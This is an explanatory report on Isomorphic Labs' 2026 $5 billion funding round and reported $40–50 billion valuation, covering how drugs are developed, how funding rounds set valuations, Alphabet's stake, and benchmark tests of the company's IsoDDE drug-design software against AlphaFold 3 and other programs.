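# Isomorphic Labs and its $40 billion valuation: the 2026 funding round and the evidence behind the price

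## Isomorphic Labs and how a new drug reaches patients

Isomorphic Labs is a London drug-design company in the Alphabet group. On 8 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that it was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation*). On 17 November, the company announced a $5 billion funding round but did not give a valuation (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

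A valuation is the value of a whole company implied by the price investors pay for a share of it. When Isomorphic announced the round, it had no drug on the market and none in human trials. Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*, described its drugs on 5 November as still preclinical, meaning that work on them had so far taken place only on computers, in the laboratory or in animals. Investors could look at the company's people, software, contracts and early results. How much weight each of these deserves depends on which part of drug development it relates to.

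### Origin and leadership

Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic in November 2021, while he was chief executive of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The year before, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 had solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Accurate shapes are useful to drug designers because most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and a molecule attaches well only where it fits. In its founding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2021) called itself "a new Alphabet company" that would build on AlphaFold 2 and look for partners among drug companies. Hassabis took the name from the mathematical term for a mapping that preserves structure, because he suspected that biology and information science share an underlying structure. He wrote that biology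 is probably too messy for neat equations and may suit AI for that reason. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) describes the company's purpose more plainly, as making a business out of AlphaFold.

Alphabet is both the parent of Isomorphic Labs and one of its investors. Isomorphic Labs (2022) called itself an Alphabet subsidiary, and Alphabet's annual report for 2025 (*ITEM 1. BUSINESS*) still places it among the "Other Bets", the businesses outside Google, which include the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Since March 2025 Isomorphic has also sold shares to outside investors, in three announced rounds according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Alphabet invested more money in both of the 2026 rounds. Its current stake is not public. Hassabis declined to disclose the stake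 or the valuation at the time of the May 2026 round, according to the Chinese business reporter 董 in *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判*.

Hassabis is still Isomorphic's chief executive. He and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for their work on protein structure prediction. For most of Isomorphic's life he also ran DeepMind, now called Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026 he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and handed the daily running of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) contains the messages that he and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, sent to staff about the change. Hassabis wrote that he would be "leaning into" his role at Isomorphic. He also kept a good deal of other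 work, including advising the laboratory's leaders and working on strategy with Pichai, so Isomorphic gets more of his time than before, but not all of it.

Max Jaderberg, the president, also has a background in machine learning. He earned his doctorate in computer vision at Oxford, co-founded an image-recognition company that Google bought in 2014, and led a research team at DeepMind before joining Isomorphic as director of machine learning. The company hired people with drug-making experience from outside. Its first chief scientific officer, Miles Congreve, had helped design 20 drugs that reached human trials and had co-invented ribociclib, a marketed breast cancer treatment. Isomorphic has its headquarters in London and other offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Lausanne.

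### Two lines of business

Isomorphic designs molecules for large drug companies and develops drugs of its own. For both, it uses the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), a set of AI models that it has not released. Isomorphic Labs' *Our Tech* describes the company's own scientists running the software on partners' projects and internal ones to design molecules that might become medicines. On this account, Isomorphic does not appear to be a software firm that sells licences, although Deutscher calls IsoDDE its flagship product and 董 describes the partnership business as supplying AI models to drug companies.

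The partners are Eli Lilly and Novartis, both since January 2024, and Johnson & Johnson, since January 2026. Isomorphic Labs (2024) described a common industry payment structure for the two earlier contracts. The partner makes an upfront payment on signing, and further milestone payments only if the work reaches set goals. If a drug goes on sale, the partner may also owe royalties, a percentage of the revenue. The headline value of such a contract is therefore the most the partner might pay before royalties, and a failed project brings in only a fraction of it.

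The Lilly partnership and the original Novartis contract focus on small molecules, which are drugs made of a relatively simple chemical compound, such as aspirin. The Johnson & Johnson agreement also includes biologics, which are large-molecule drugs such as antibodies or insulin (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), although Deutscher describes all three partnerships as focusing on small molecules. Johnson & Johnson contributes its experience of discovering and developing drugs. Novartis has since extended its contract by up to three research programmes, according to Isomorphic Labs' partnerships page, which at least suggests that Novartis was not disappointed with the first year's work.

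Isomorphic's own drugs are for cancer and immune disease. The company describes the most advanced on its current home page as moving towards the clinic, meaning tests in people. A company that develops its own drug has to pay for the later stages or find someone who will, and it loses that money if the drug fails. If the drug succeeds, it keeps the proceeds instead of the percentage it would get from a partnership. Isomorphic said in November that part of the new $5 billion would go towards an organisation for clinical development, which it would hardly need if it only designed molecules for others.

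### From a target to an approved drug

Drug developers begin by choosing a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug is meant to act on. Aspirin, for example, eases pain by blocking an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, which the body uses to make substances that cause pain and inflammation. For a new drug, the choice of target rests on a hypothesis that changing the protein's activity will change the course of the disease. Biologists look for support in genetics (people born with a faulty version of the protein's gene may be unusually healthy or unusually ill), in samples of diseased tissue, and in experiments that switch the gene off in cells or animals. The hypothesis can still be wrong, in which case a drug that acts on its target exactly as intended will not help patients.

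IsoDDE's published capabilities are only marginally relevant to this step. A drug usually needs a pocket, a hollow on the target where it can settle, and some proteins that biologists would like to target have no obvious one. Pockets also change shape and, as Deutscher notes, can temporarily disappear. Isomorphic has trained its models to find pockets from the protein's makeup alone, and a newly found pocket can make an unusable target usable. Finding a pocket doesn't show that the target matters in the disease. The company wrote in November that it would expand into new biology and work with partners on the mechanisms of disease, so it evidently wants to do more of this step than it does now.

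Next, chemists look for a molecule that binds to the target. Traditionally, they screen a large collection of perhaps a million compounds. Robots add each compound to the protein, and the chemists keep the few that show an effect. Isomorphic cites an estimate of 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, so a collection of a million covers one part in 10^54, and faster screening would add little. Jaderberg makes the same point about prediction by computer, since accurate predictions for a billion molecules would still leave nearly all the possibilities unexplored. For this reason, IsoDDE has models that generate new designs as well as models that predict how each design would behave. The software then refines the promising designs before scientists decide what to make.

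AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic published in 2024, predicts the joint structure of a protein and other molecules, including a potential drug. A chemist can see from that structure where the molecule would sit, but can't determine from the structure alone how strongly it would bind, a quantity called binding affinity. A molecule that fits neatly may still bind too weakly to be useful. IsoDDE also includes a model for predicting affinity.

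The first molecule found to bind to a target almost never becomes the drug. Chemists spend much of the early work improving several of its properties together. The molecule should bind tightly to its target and leave similar proteins alone. It should also dissolve, pass from the gut into the blood if it is to be a pill, and survive the liver long enough to act, without being toxic. Aspirin is not selective enough. It blocks two forms of the enzyme cyclooxygenase, one of which helps protect the stomach lining, so it can cause stomach bleeding. Improving one property can also worsen another. For example, adding a greasy chemical group often strengthens binding but makes the molecule harder to dissolve. Chemists therefore design a variant, make it, test it, and use the result to design the next one, commonly through hundreds or thousands of compounds.

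IsoDDE mainly addresses the search for a binding molecule and this loop of improvement. If its predictions are good, chemists can discard poor variants before spending weeks making them, and can try kinds of molecules they would not otherwise have thought of. They still have to make and test the remaining compounds to find out whether the predictions are right.

When a molecule looks good enough, the developer names it a candidate and begins the formal preclinical tests. Toxicologists give rising doses to animals, normally of two species, to find out which organs it harms and at what level. Other teams work out how the body absorbs and removes it, and how to manufacture it to a consistent standard. "Preclinical" can refer to these safety studies alone, but people in the industry also use it for everything before the first human dose, back to the earliest laboratory experiment. Isomorphic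 reported "positive preclinical results" in November, which could equally describe a compound that binds well in a test tube or one that has finished its animal studies.

The developer then needs permission to test the drug in people. In the United States, it files an Investigational New Drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application includes the animal results, the manufacturing details and the trial plan. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Regulators in Britain and the European Union have their own versions of this review.

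Human trials normally have three phases. In phase 1, doctors give the drug to a small group, typically a few dozen people, mainly to learn whether it is safe and what dose the body tolerates. The volunteers are often healthy, though cancer drugs are usually tested in patients from the start. In phase 2, doctors treat a larger group who have the disease, often a few hundred people, and look for first signs of benefit. If biologists chose the wrong target years earlier, this phase tends to reveal it. In phase 3, doctors randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or a comparison treatment, so that the developer can show a benefit that luck or the choice of patients would not explain. If the results hold up, the developer applies for approval, and the regulator reviews the whole record before it allows the drug on sale. Most drugs that enter trials are never approved. In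 2022, Isomorphic put the share that wins FDA approval at about 12 percent.

No software replaces these phases, and Isomorphic does not claim otherwise. The company writes on its home page that "a structure prediction is not a medicine" and that a medicine must act on its target, avoid similar molecules, and safely change the course of a disease. Chemists can use IsoDDE to work on the first two at the design stage, but they can establish the third only in patients. Better design could still improve a drug's odds in trials, because a more selective molecule should cause fewer side effects and a longer-lasting one may need a lower dose. It helps much less if the drug is aimed at the wrong target. The value of Isomorphic's software therefore depends partly on what share of drug failures is due to the molecule rather than the biology.

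### How a funding round sets a valuation

Isomorphic's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so their price is set when the company sells new shares to investors. It has done this in rounds called Series A, Series B and, in November 2026, Series C. For example, if a company with 90 million shares sells 10 million new ones at $500 each, it raises $5 billion, and its 100 million shares are together worth $50 billion. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the new cash. The pre-money valuation, the value investors put on the company before their investment, is $5 billion less, or $45 billion. In a round of this size, the difference noticeably affects how much of the company investors get. If $40 billion were Isomorphic's post-money valuation, $5 billion would buy 12.5 percent of the company. If it were the pre-money valuation, the company would be worth $45 billion after the round,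 and the same money would buy about 11.1 percent. In either case, investors pay only for the new shares, and the valuation applies the price of those shares to all the existing ones too.

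## What was reported and announced about the funding

Both figures quoted for Isomorphic's valuation, $40 billion and $50 billion, come from Bloomberg, which cited unnamed sources. The company has confirmed the size of the round and most of the investors, but not the valuation.

### Two reports from unnamed people

Bloomberg published its first story on 8 October 2026. According to 董, people familiar with the matter said that the talks were at an early stage and that a deal would value Isomorphic at $40 billion or more, possibly as much as $50 billion. They warned that the details could change. Isomorphic did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The story did not give the size of the deal, according to Deutscher, and Bloomberg's sources did not say who was expected to invest. Without an amount or named investors, the reported range is closer to an asking price than an agreed price,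 and Deutscher wrote that Isomorphic was "eyeing" the valuation.

Other outlets repeated the story within hours, but their headlines gave the valuation differently. Gonzalez (2026), in *Alphabet’s biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation*, gave the bottom of the range as if it were the price, although the web address of the Bloomberg story that Gonzalez links to contains the words "at least 40 billion". Deutscher's headline gave "up to $50B" and 董's gave "at least" $40 billion. All three took the figure from the same Bloomberg story, so they add no evidence beyond the original report.

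Bloomberg published a second story on 4 November. Dina wrote in The Next Web the next day that the talks were now about raising roughly $5 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion. The sources were again unnamed, and again said that the financing had not closed and could change. Dina added that The Next Web had not verified the report. In four weeks the valuation had moved to the top of the October range. Investors may have bid the price up, or the first sources may have been cautious. Either way, about $50 billion is a better guess at the final valuation than the older figure of $40 billion.

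There is some reason to trust that guess, because Bloomberg's sources have been right about Isomorphic before. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026), published on 8 May, reported advanced talks on a round of more than $2 billion, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, with Alphabet taking part. Four days later, Isomorphic announced a $2.1 billion round led by Thrive, with money from Alphabet. The November story was also right about the amount. People who know the size of a round usually know its price too, because the company and its investors negotiate the two together. But Isomorphic later confirmed only the amount, not the price. Some of the people who would know the price (the company's managers, its existing shareholders and the new investors) also stand to gain from a high figure becoming public.

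### The announcement of 17 November

Isomorphic Labs announced the $5 billion Series C in a press release on 17 November. Two venture capital firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led the round. A third, Andreessen Horowitz, also invested, as did "several other new investors" whom the company did not name. All the existing investors took part. The lead investor in a round normally negotiates the price with the company, and the others then buy on much the same terms. Thrive led both earlier rounds, so it already owned shares when it led the second. Greenoaks and Sequoia were new to the company, so neither had an earlier stake whose value a higher price would raise.

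The company called the round "oversubscribed", which means investors offered more money than it accepted. It did not say how much more. If that is accurate, the company could probably have sold more shares at the same price, whatever it was.

*Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the company did not disclose its valuation. MoveTheNeedle.news, a day later, cites Reuters for the same point and says the company declined to disclose it. The press release quotes Neil Mehta of Greenoaks and Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia on the importance of the work, but neither mentions what his firm paid. Isomorphic also did not say how much each investor contributed or whether it received the whole $5 billion at once. The second omission could matter because investors in young drug companies sometimes pay in instalments, with the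 later ones depending on results.

When Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May, BioSpace's *AI-fueled Isomorphic bags $2.1B, the second largest biotech round ever* reported that the largest biotech round was the $3 billion Altos Labs started with in 2022. Isomorphic's November round was two-thirds larger than Altos's.

### The two earlier rounds

Isomorphic has announced three funding rounds totaling $7.7 billion. It raised $7.1 billion of that in two rounds in 2026, about six months apart.

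| Announced | Amount | Lead investors | Alphabet and its funds | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV | None |
| 12 May 2026 (Series B) | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG | MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
| 17 November 2026 (Series C) | $5 billion | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG | Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |

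Isomorphic Labs (2025) called the March 2025 round its "first external funding round" and did not use the term Series A, though the names of the later rounds imply it. However, Thrive was the only investor named in that round from outside the Alphabet family. Alphabet finances the venture capital funds GV, formerly Google Ventures, and CapitalG. In May 2026, the company added more investors from outside Alphabet, including two state-backed ones, MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

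Isomorphic did not give a valuation for either of these rounds. Reuters' *Google-Spinoff Isomorphic Raises $2.1 Billion to Scale AI-driven Drug Discovery* (2026) described the May round as completed "at an undisclosed valuation", but 董 writes that the valuation under discussion in October was far higher than in the previous round. This may well be true, since companies seldom raise so much new money at an unchanged valuation, but nobody outside the deal can calculate the increase without the May figure.

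Isomorphic's filings at Companies House, the British company register, include share prices from before outside investors bought in. According to a 2024 article from the technology news site Sifted, reposted by BeBeez, the company issued £89 million of shares at £1 each in 2021 and another £182 million at £1.65 each in 2024. That makes 89 million shares in the first issue and about 110 million in the second. If it issued no other shares, all its shares were worth about £330 million at the 2024 price.

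The £330 million and $50 billion figures aren't comparable, because Alphabet ultimately owned the whole company in 2024 and so was in effect on both sides of the sale. A parent company that buys new shares in its own subsidiary is moving money within the group and has little reason to negotiate the price. The £1.65 that the group wrote on the form therefore doesn't show what an independent investor would have paid.

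### Alphabet's stake

Alphabet's exact stake is not public. Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a summary of the company register from December 2025, lists Alphabet Inc. as the company's only "person with significant control". In British law, this usually means someone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes, directly or through other companies. Alphabet probably holds well over a quarter, but the register entry does not establish that.

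Endole also lists a single shareholder, which is odd because the company had sold shares to Thrive nine months earlier. There are two likely explanations, and either would make the list poor evidence that Alphabet still owns everything. The list may have been out of date, because British companies confirm their shareholders once a year and Isomorphic's latest confirmation at that point was dated 23 February 2025, five weeks before the first outside round. Alternatively, Thrive and the others may have bought shares in a holding company above the British one, in which case their names would never appear on the British company's list. Endole shows that the British company issued new shares on 31 March 2025, the day Isomorphic announced the first round. That fits either explanation, because a holding company could have used the investors' cash to buy the new shares.

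Alphabet's reports to shareholders are even less helpful because they give the results of the Other Bets only as a group. Other Bets revenue was $382 million for the three months to 30 June 2026, compared with $373 million a year earlier (Alphabet, 2026). That total includes Isomorphic, whose share cannot be separated out.

Alphabet's accounts may not reveal the valuation either. When a private company that Alphabet partly owns but does not control sells shares at a new price, Alphabet adjusts the value of its stake to match. It carried such stakes at $124.3 billion at the end of June. A controlled subsidiary's revenue and costs go into the group's accounts instead, and a higher share price in a funding round does not produce a gain. Isomorphic's place among the Other Bets suggests that it is still a controlled subsidiary. If so, Alphabet's next accounts are unlikely to show a gain from which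 analysts could work out the price.

The size of Alphabet's contributions is also unclear. 董 cites reports that it supplied "a large part" of the $2.1 billion in May. For November, Isomorphic reported "continued significant investment from Alphabet" but gave no figure. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, attributed the May investment to the technology's "early promise". This is more guarded than Jaderberg's statement, in the same press release, that the drug design engine works. Because Alphabet contributed, outsiders have put in less than the $7.7 billion total, perhaps much less. This matters for judging the price because a parent company may have reasons to support a subsidiary that an ordinary investor does not share.

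### The British government's stake

The UK Sovereign AI Fund is a government venture capital fund that began work in April 2026 with around £500 million, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*. Isomorphic was one of its first three direct investments. The government has withheld the amount as commercially sensitive, but the UK Government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* gives the fund's typical investment as £1 million to £10 million. It adds that each company's circumstances will differ, so the Isomorphic investment could fall outside that range. An investment within the range would be less than 1 percent of the May round and would give the fund a tiny stake in the company.

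The fund invested again in November, again without disclosing the amount, so its participation is weak evidence that $50 billion is a sensible price. The government also has aims besides profit, including keeping AI companies in Britain. Sovereign AI offers Isomorphic help with visas and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers, as well as money (Sovereign AI, 2026).

### What share of the company $5 billion buys

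If Bloomberg's November figure of $50 billion is right and is the post-money valuation, the new investors' $5 billion buys 10 percent of the company. If it is the pre-money valuation, the company is worth $55 billion after the round, and their stake is about 9.1 percent.

Bloomberg's figure, as other outlets relay it, isn't labeled pre-money or post-money. Dina's wording in early November, that the round "would put" the valuation at about $50 billion, fits the post-money reading slightly better, though journalists use the phrase loosely. The two readings differ by $5 billion, which is less than the uncertainty in "about". A post-money valuation of $47 billion would give the investors 10.6 percent, and one of $53 billion would give them 9.4 percent.

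Existing shareholders lose a corresponding part of their percentage unless they buy some of the new shares. If the valuation is post-money, someone who owned 1 percent of Isomorphic before the round and bought nothing would own 0.9 percent afterward. Alphabet bought some of the new shares. If, for example, it had owned 80 percent beforehand and supplied $2 billion of the $5 billion (the 80 percent and $2 billion are invented), its existing stake would shrink to 72 percent and its new shares would add 4 percent, for a total of 76 percent. The other investors in the round would get 6 percent for their $3 billion. Alphabet can therefore bring in a lot of outside money while giving up very little of the company, provided that the price is high and it keeps investing.

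### What the money is for

Isomorphic has not published a budget for the $5 billion, but its stated purposes for the funding have widened from one round to the next. In March 2025, it planned to fund AI research, hire more staff, and move its own drugs into clinical development. In May 2026, it emphasised using IsoDDE at a larger scale and hiring, including people with clinical experience. In November, it again listed the software and added research into the biology of disease, "global infrastructure" for AI-led bioengineering, and an organisation for running trials.

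These are large plans for a company that was recently small. According to Endole, the British company had 125 employees at the end of 2024, up from 71 a year earlier, and £26 million in the bank. It has certainly grown since, but most of the organisation meant to spend the $5 billion must either be new or not exist yet.

One purpose of the funding is to work on more types of drug. Hassabis told Bloomberg, in an interview that Dina summarises, that Isomorphic would use the money to expand beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", including biologics. A modality is a type of drug, such as a small-molecule pill or an injected antibody. The company had already said in March 2025 that its software worked across several modalities, but the commitment to spend money on such drugs is new. Biologics need different laboratory skills and factories from small molecules, and each additional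 type of drug makes the company more expensive to run.

Hassabis also said that the company had more than 20 programmes under way and was aiming for a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year". He presumably did not mean this as a forecast for the next few years, since Isomorphic has yet to test a drug in people. But the ambition helps to explain the price. A company with 20 ordinary early-stage programmes would be hard to value at $50 billion, so investors at that price are probably paying mostly for programmes that do not yet exist.

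The most concrete of the stated purposes is trial preparation, which the company described as "translational and clinical development infrastructure". Translational work connects laboratory results with patients, for example by finding a blood test that shows whether a drug is reaching its target, or by using animal data to work out a safe first dose. Clinical development means running the trials, which requires doctors, statisticians and regulatory specialists. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the money would speed up the move towards trials and that the regulatory submissions were on track, but he declined to repeat his earlier forecast that trials would begin by the end of 2026. He said there would be more to announce in 2027.

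The remaining large expense is computing. Isomorphic needs many specialised chips to train its models and run them on enormous numbers of possible molecules. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the company has "very secure compute pipelines", at a time when, Dina reports, turmoil at the chip maker Nvidia was worrying some AI companies. He has better grounds for this claim than most heads of start-ups would, because Alphabet designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and sells computing through Google Cloud, and the British government has promised access to its supercomputers. If Google Cloud is the main supplier and charges for the service, some of the $5 billion will go back to Alphabet.

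## Tests of the drug design software on known answers

Most of the public evidence that IsoDDE works is in a technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, which Isomorphic Labs posted on 10 February 2026, nine months before it announced the $5 billion round. The company's scientists ran the software on problems that laboratories had already solved and compared its answers with those of AlphaFold 3 and other programs. Such a retrospective test can cover hundreds of cases in the time a chemist would need to make and test a few molecules.

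### How AlphaFold 3 predicts a structure

Isomorphic has not explained how IsoDDE works, but it and Google DeepMind have published the design of AlphaFold 3, which most rival programs follow. Researchers call these programs co-folding models because they predict the shape of the protein and the position of the candidate molecule together. The user supplies the protein's amino acid sequence and the candidate molecule's chemical structure, meaning its atoms and the bonds between them.

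The program first searches databases for related proteins, often from other species, and lines up their sequences. Two positions that have tended to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to compensate for a change at the other. The program can also use known structures of similar proteins as templates.

The program then builds a table with a row and a column for every amino acid in the protein and every atom in the candidate molecule. A protein of 300 amino acids and a molecule of 30 atoms give a table of 330 by 330, or about 109,000 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers encoding what the program has inferred about that pair, such as how close together they are likely to be. A neural network repeatedly revises the table to make the pairs consistent. For example, if A is next to B and B is next to C, then A cannot be far from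 C.

In the last stage, the program turns the table into a structure (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*). It starts with all the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible arrangement, using the table as a guide. Its developers trained it to do this by adding random noise to known structures and having it recover the originals. Image generators use the same method, called diffusion.

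A different random start can produce a different structure, so users normally generate several and keep the one with the highest confidence score. Jang and colleagues generated 25 for each case. The program can easily rank a wrong structure first. In *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested their own model, OpenDDE, on newly published antibody structures. It produced at least one acceptable structure in 80.1 percent of cases, but its top-ranked structure was acceptable in only 66.4 percent. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) proposes considering how closely the generated structures agree, alongside the confidence score.

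AlphaFold 3 predicts structures from patterns in its training data, not by calculating the physical forces between atoms. That data comes mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* attributes most of the weaknesses of current co-folding models to the archive's lack of variety. It has many structures of well-studied proteins with similar molecules attached, but few or none of most other proteins. The program can therefore place a new molecule in a familiar pocket based on where similar ones sit, but it has fewer relevant examples for an unfamiliar pocket. Evolutionary data can't help with the candidate molecule either, because a newly designed compound has no relatives in other species.

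### Small molecules in unfamiliar pockets

When it announced the results, Isomorphic Labs (2026) acknowledged that AlphaFold 3 can struggle with structures unlike its training data. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues had built a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers, to measure this problem. The benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 structures of proteins with small molecules attached, all published after the training data of the tested models ended. Škrinjar and colleagues grouped the cases by their similarity to the training structures. According to Walters in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, the comparison includes the protein's sequence and its binding pocket. The hardest group has similarity scores of 0 to 20 out of 100.

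A prediction usually counts as correct if the molecule's atoms lie within about 2 ångströms of their true positions on average and its contacts with the protein are mostly right. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long. In the hardest group, IsoDDE succeeded in 50 percent of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 23.3 percent, according to *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, a trade-press summary of the technical report.

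The hardest group is small, with 90 molecules in Jang and colleagues' version. If Isomorphic used the same 90, IsoDDE placed 45 correctly and AlphaFold 3 placed 21, which is too big a difference to put down to luck. The exact ratio is less certain. Isomorphic says IsoDDE "more than doubles" AlphaFold 3's accuracy, but AlphaFold 3 got 28.9 percent right when Jang and colleagues ran it on their 90 molecules, and IsoDDE would be 1.7 times as accurate as that.

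Some of these cases are hard because the protein changes shape. In one example from the announcement, a molecule sits between two copies of the immune-system protein NKG2D, in a pocket that is hidden until the molecule is there. IsoDDE predicted this structure correctly and AlphaFold 3 did not. On FoldBench, a broader benchmark, IsoDDE's lead on small molecules was much narrower, at 76.0 percent to 64.9 percent. Its advantage therefore seems to be greatest where AlphaFold 3 was weakest. That would be useful in drug design, since chemists know few binders for many attractive target proteins, but IsoDDE still got half of the hardest cases wrong.

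### Antibodies and their targets

An antibody attaches to its target, or antigen, mainly through a set of loops at its tip. These loops vary so much between antibodies that comparing related sequences does little to help predict their structure. Isomorphic tested IsoDDE on 334 antibody-antigen pairs that had little similarity to the training data. It scored the predictions with DockQ, which measures how closely the predicted contact surface matches the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.23 normally counts as acceptable, and one above 0.8 as high quality.

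IsoDDE reached high quality in 39 percent of the 334 cases, compared with 17 percent for AlphaFold 3 and 2 percent for Boltz-2, an open model developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Isomorphic presents these results as improvements of 2.3 times and 19.8 times. The 19.8 is a poor guide to IsoDDE's quality because Boltz-2 reached high quality in only about seven cases, so any decent score would be many times higher. The comparison with AlphaFold 3 is more informative, but it depends on how strict the standard is. On FoldBench, where an acceptable structure is enough, IsoDDE scored 75.6 percent on antibodies and AlphaFold 3 scored 47.9 percent, a ratio of 1.6.

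An antibody's most variable loop, CDR-H3, often does much of the binding. IsoDDE placed the loop's backbone within 2 ångströms of its known position in 70 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for AlphaFold 3 and 43 percent for Boltz-2. When Isomorphic ran IsoDDE from 1,000 random seeds for each case, the share of high-quality structures rose from 39 to 59 percent, according to the trade-press summary. A company with more computing power can therefore get better predictions from the same model, but Isomorphic has not disclosed the cost per prediction.

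AlphaFold 3's results on antibodies vary widely from test to test. It reached high accuracy in 8.9 percent of cases in *What has AlphaFold3 learned about antibody and nanobody docking*, 17 percent in Isomorphic's test and 24.7 percent when Jang and colleagues ran it on FoldBench. The cases and the number of attempts differed each time. IsoDDE's 39 percent is therefore useful mainly for comparison with the other programs' scores on the same 334 cases.

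### Binding affinity

Predicting how strongly a molecule binds is closer to the daily work of chemists, who must decide which of many variants to make next. The established method, free-energy perturbation (FEP), simulates the movements of the atoms while gradually changing one molecule into another, and calculates from the laws of physics how much the change strengthens or weakens binding. FEP needs a good experimental structure, an expert to set it up, and many hours of computing for each prediction. According to *Boltz 2 towards accurate and efficient binding prediction*, Boltz-2 was the first AI model to approach FEP's performance.

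These tests score programs by the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured affinities. The correlation is 1 if the predictions and measurements lie on a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A program can score well even if all its predictions are too high by the same amount, but that error matters little for comparing variants.

Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026) describe the tests in detail in *STORM*. FEP+4 covers four proteins, all kinases, a family of enzymes that includes many cancer targets. OpenFE has ten times as many measurements but leaves out proteins embedded in cell membranes, including a large family of common drug targets. Entrants in the CASP16 prediction contest did not know the answers, but the answers were public by the time Isomorphic reported its score. The table gives Isomorphic's figures for IsoDDE and FEP+, a commercial version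 of FEP, followed by Pandit and colleagues' results for Boltz-2 and their model, STORM.

| Test | Measurements | Proteins | IsoDDE | FEP+ | Boltz-2 | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEP+4 | 87 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| OpenFE | 873 | 39 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| CASP16 | 140 | 2 | 0.75 | – | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Isomorphic Labs says that IsoDDE can surpass physics-based methods. IsoDDE's clear lead over FEP+, 0.07, comes from the smallest test, which has 87 measurements. Pandit and colleagues put the standard error of STORM's score on those measurements at about 0.05, so chance could account for a good part of that lead. On the much larger OpenFE test, the lead is 0.01. It would be safer to say that IsoDDE matches physics-based methods. Matching FEP would still be valuable, because IsoDDE does not need an experimental structure and takes far less time.

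A program can get a respectable score on these tests without representing how a molecule fits into its target. STORM, which Pandit and colleagues trained on 1.7 million past affinity measurements, has no information about three-dimensional structure. It predicts how strongly a new molecule will bind from the results of similar molecules, including their results on other proteins. It took less than half an hour to train on one graphics chip and did about as well as Boltz-2 on all three tests.

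IsoDDE scored well above STORM and, according to the trade-press summary, did equally well on molecules with low, medium and high similarity to known ones. It probably does more than STORM. But such programs may perform worse on a typical new project than they did on the three tests. Pandit and colleagues also tested a broader set of 15,304 measurements on 278 proteins, taken from recently published experiments. On this set, Boltz-2's correlation fell to 0.30 and STORM's to 0.36.

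### Unknown pockets

In the pocket test, IsoDDE received only a protein's sequence and ranked its amino acids by how likely each was to touch a bound molecule. The score is the fraction of top-ranked amino acids that are correct, averaged over short and long lists, and a perfect ranking scores 1. IsoDDE scored 0.75 on proteins published after its training data ended, while P2Rank, a widely used open program, scored 0.51.

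IsoDDE scored 0.17 on hidden pockets, which open only when a molecule binds, and P2Rank scored 0.10. Roughly five in six of the amino acids that IsoDDE proposed were wrong. Isomorphic Labs says its pocket-finding approaches the performance of laboratory methods such as fragment soaking, in which scientists soak protein crystals in small chemical fragments and look for where the fragments stick. The score of 0.17 does not support that claim for hidden pockets, though the claim may be fair for ordinary ones.

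The company's best example is nevertheless a hidden pocket on cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark damaged proteins for destruction. The drug thalidomide acts by binding to cereblon, and for about 15 years researchers believed the protein had one main place for a drug to bind. In 2026, Dippon and colleagues found a second by experiment, away from the first and invisible when empty. IsoDDE located both pockets from cereblon's sequence. When Isomorphic then specified a molecule for each pocket, the software placed them within 0.12 and 0.33 ångströms of their true positions, a small fraction of the length of a chemical bond.

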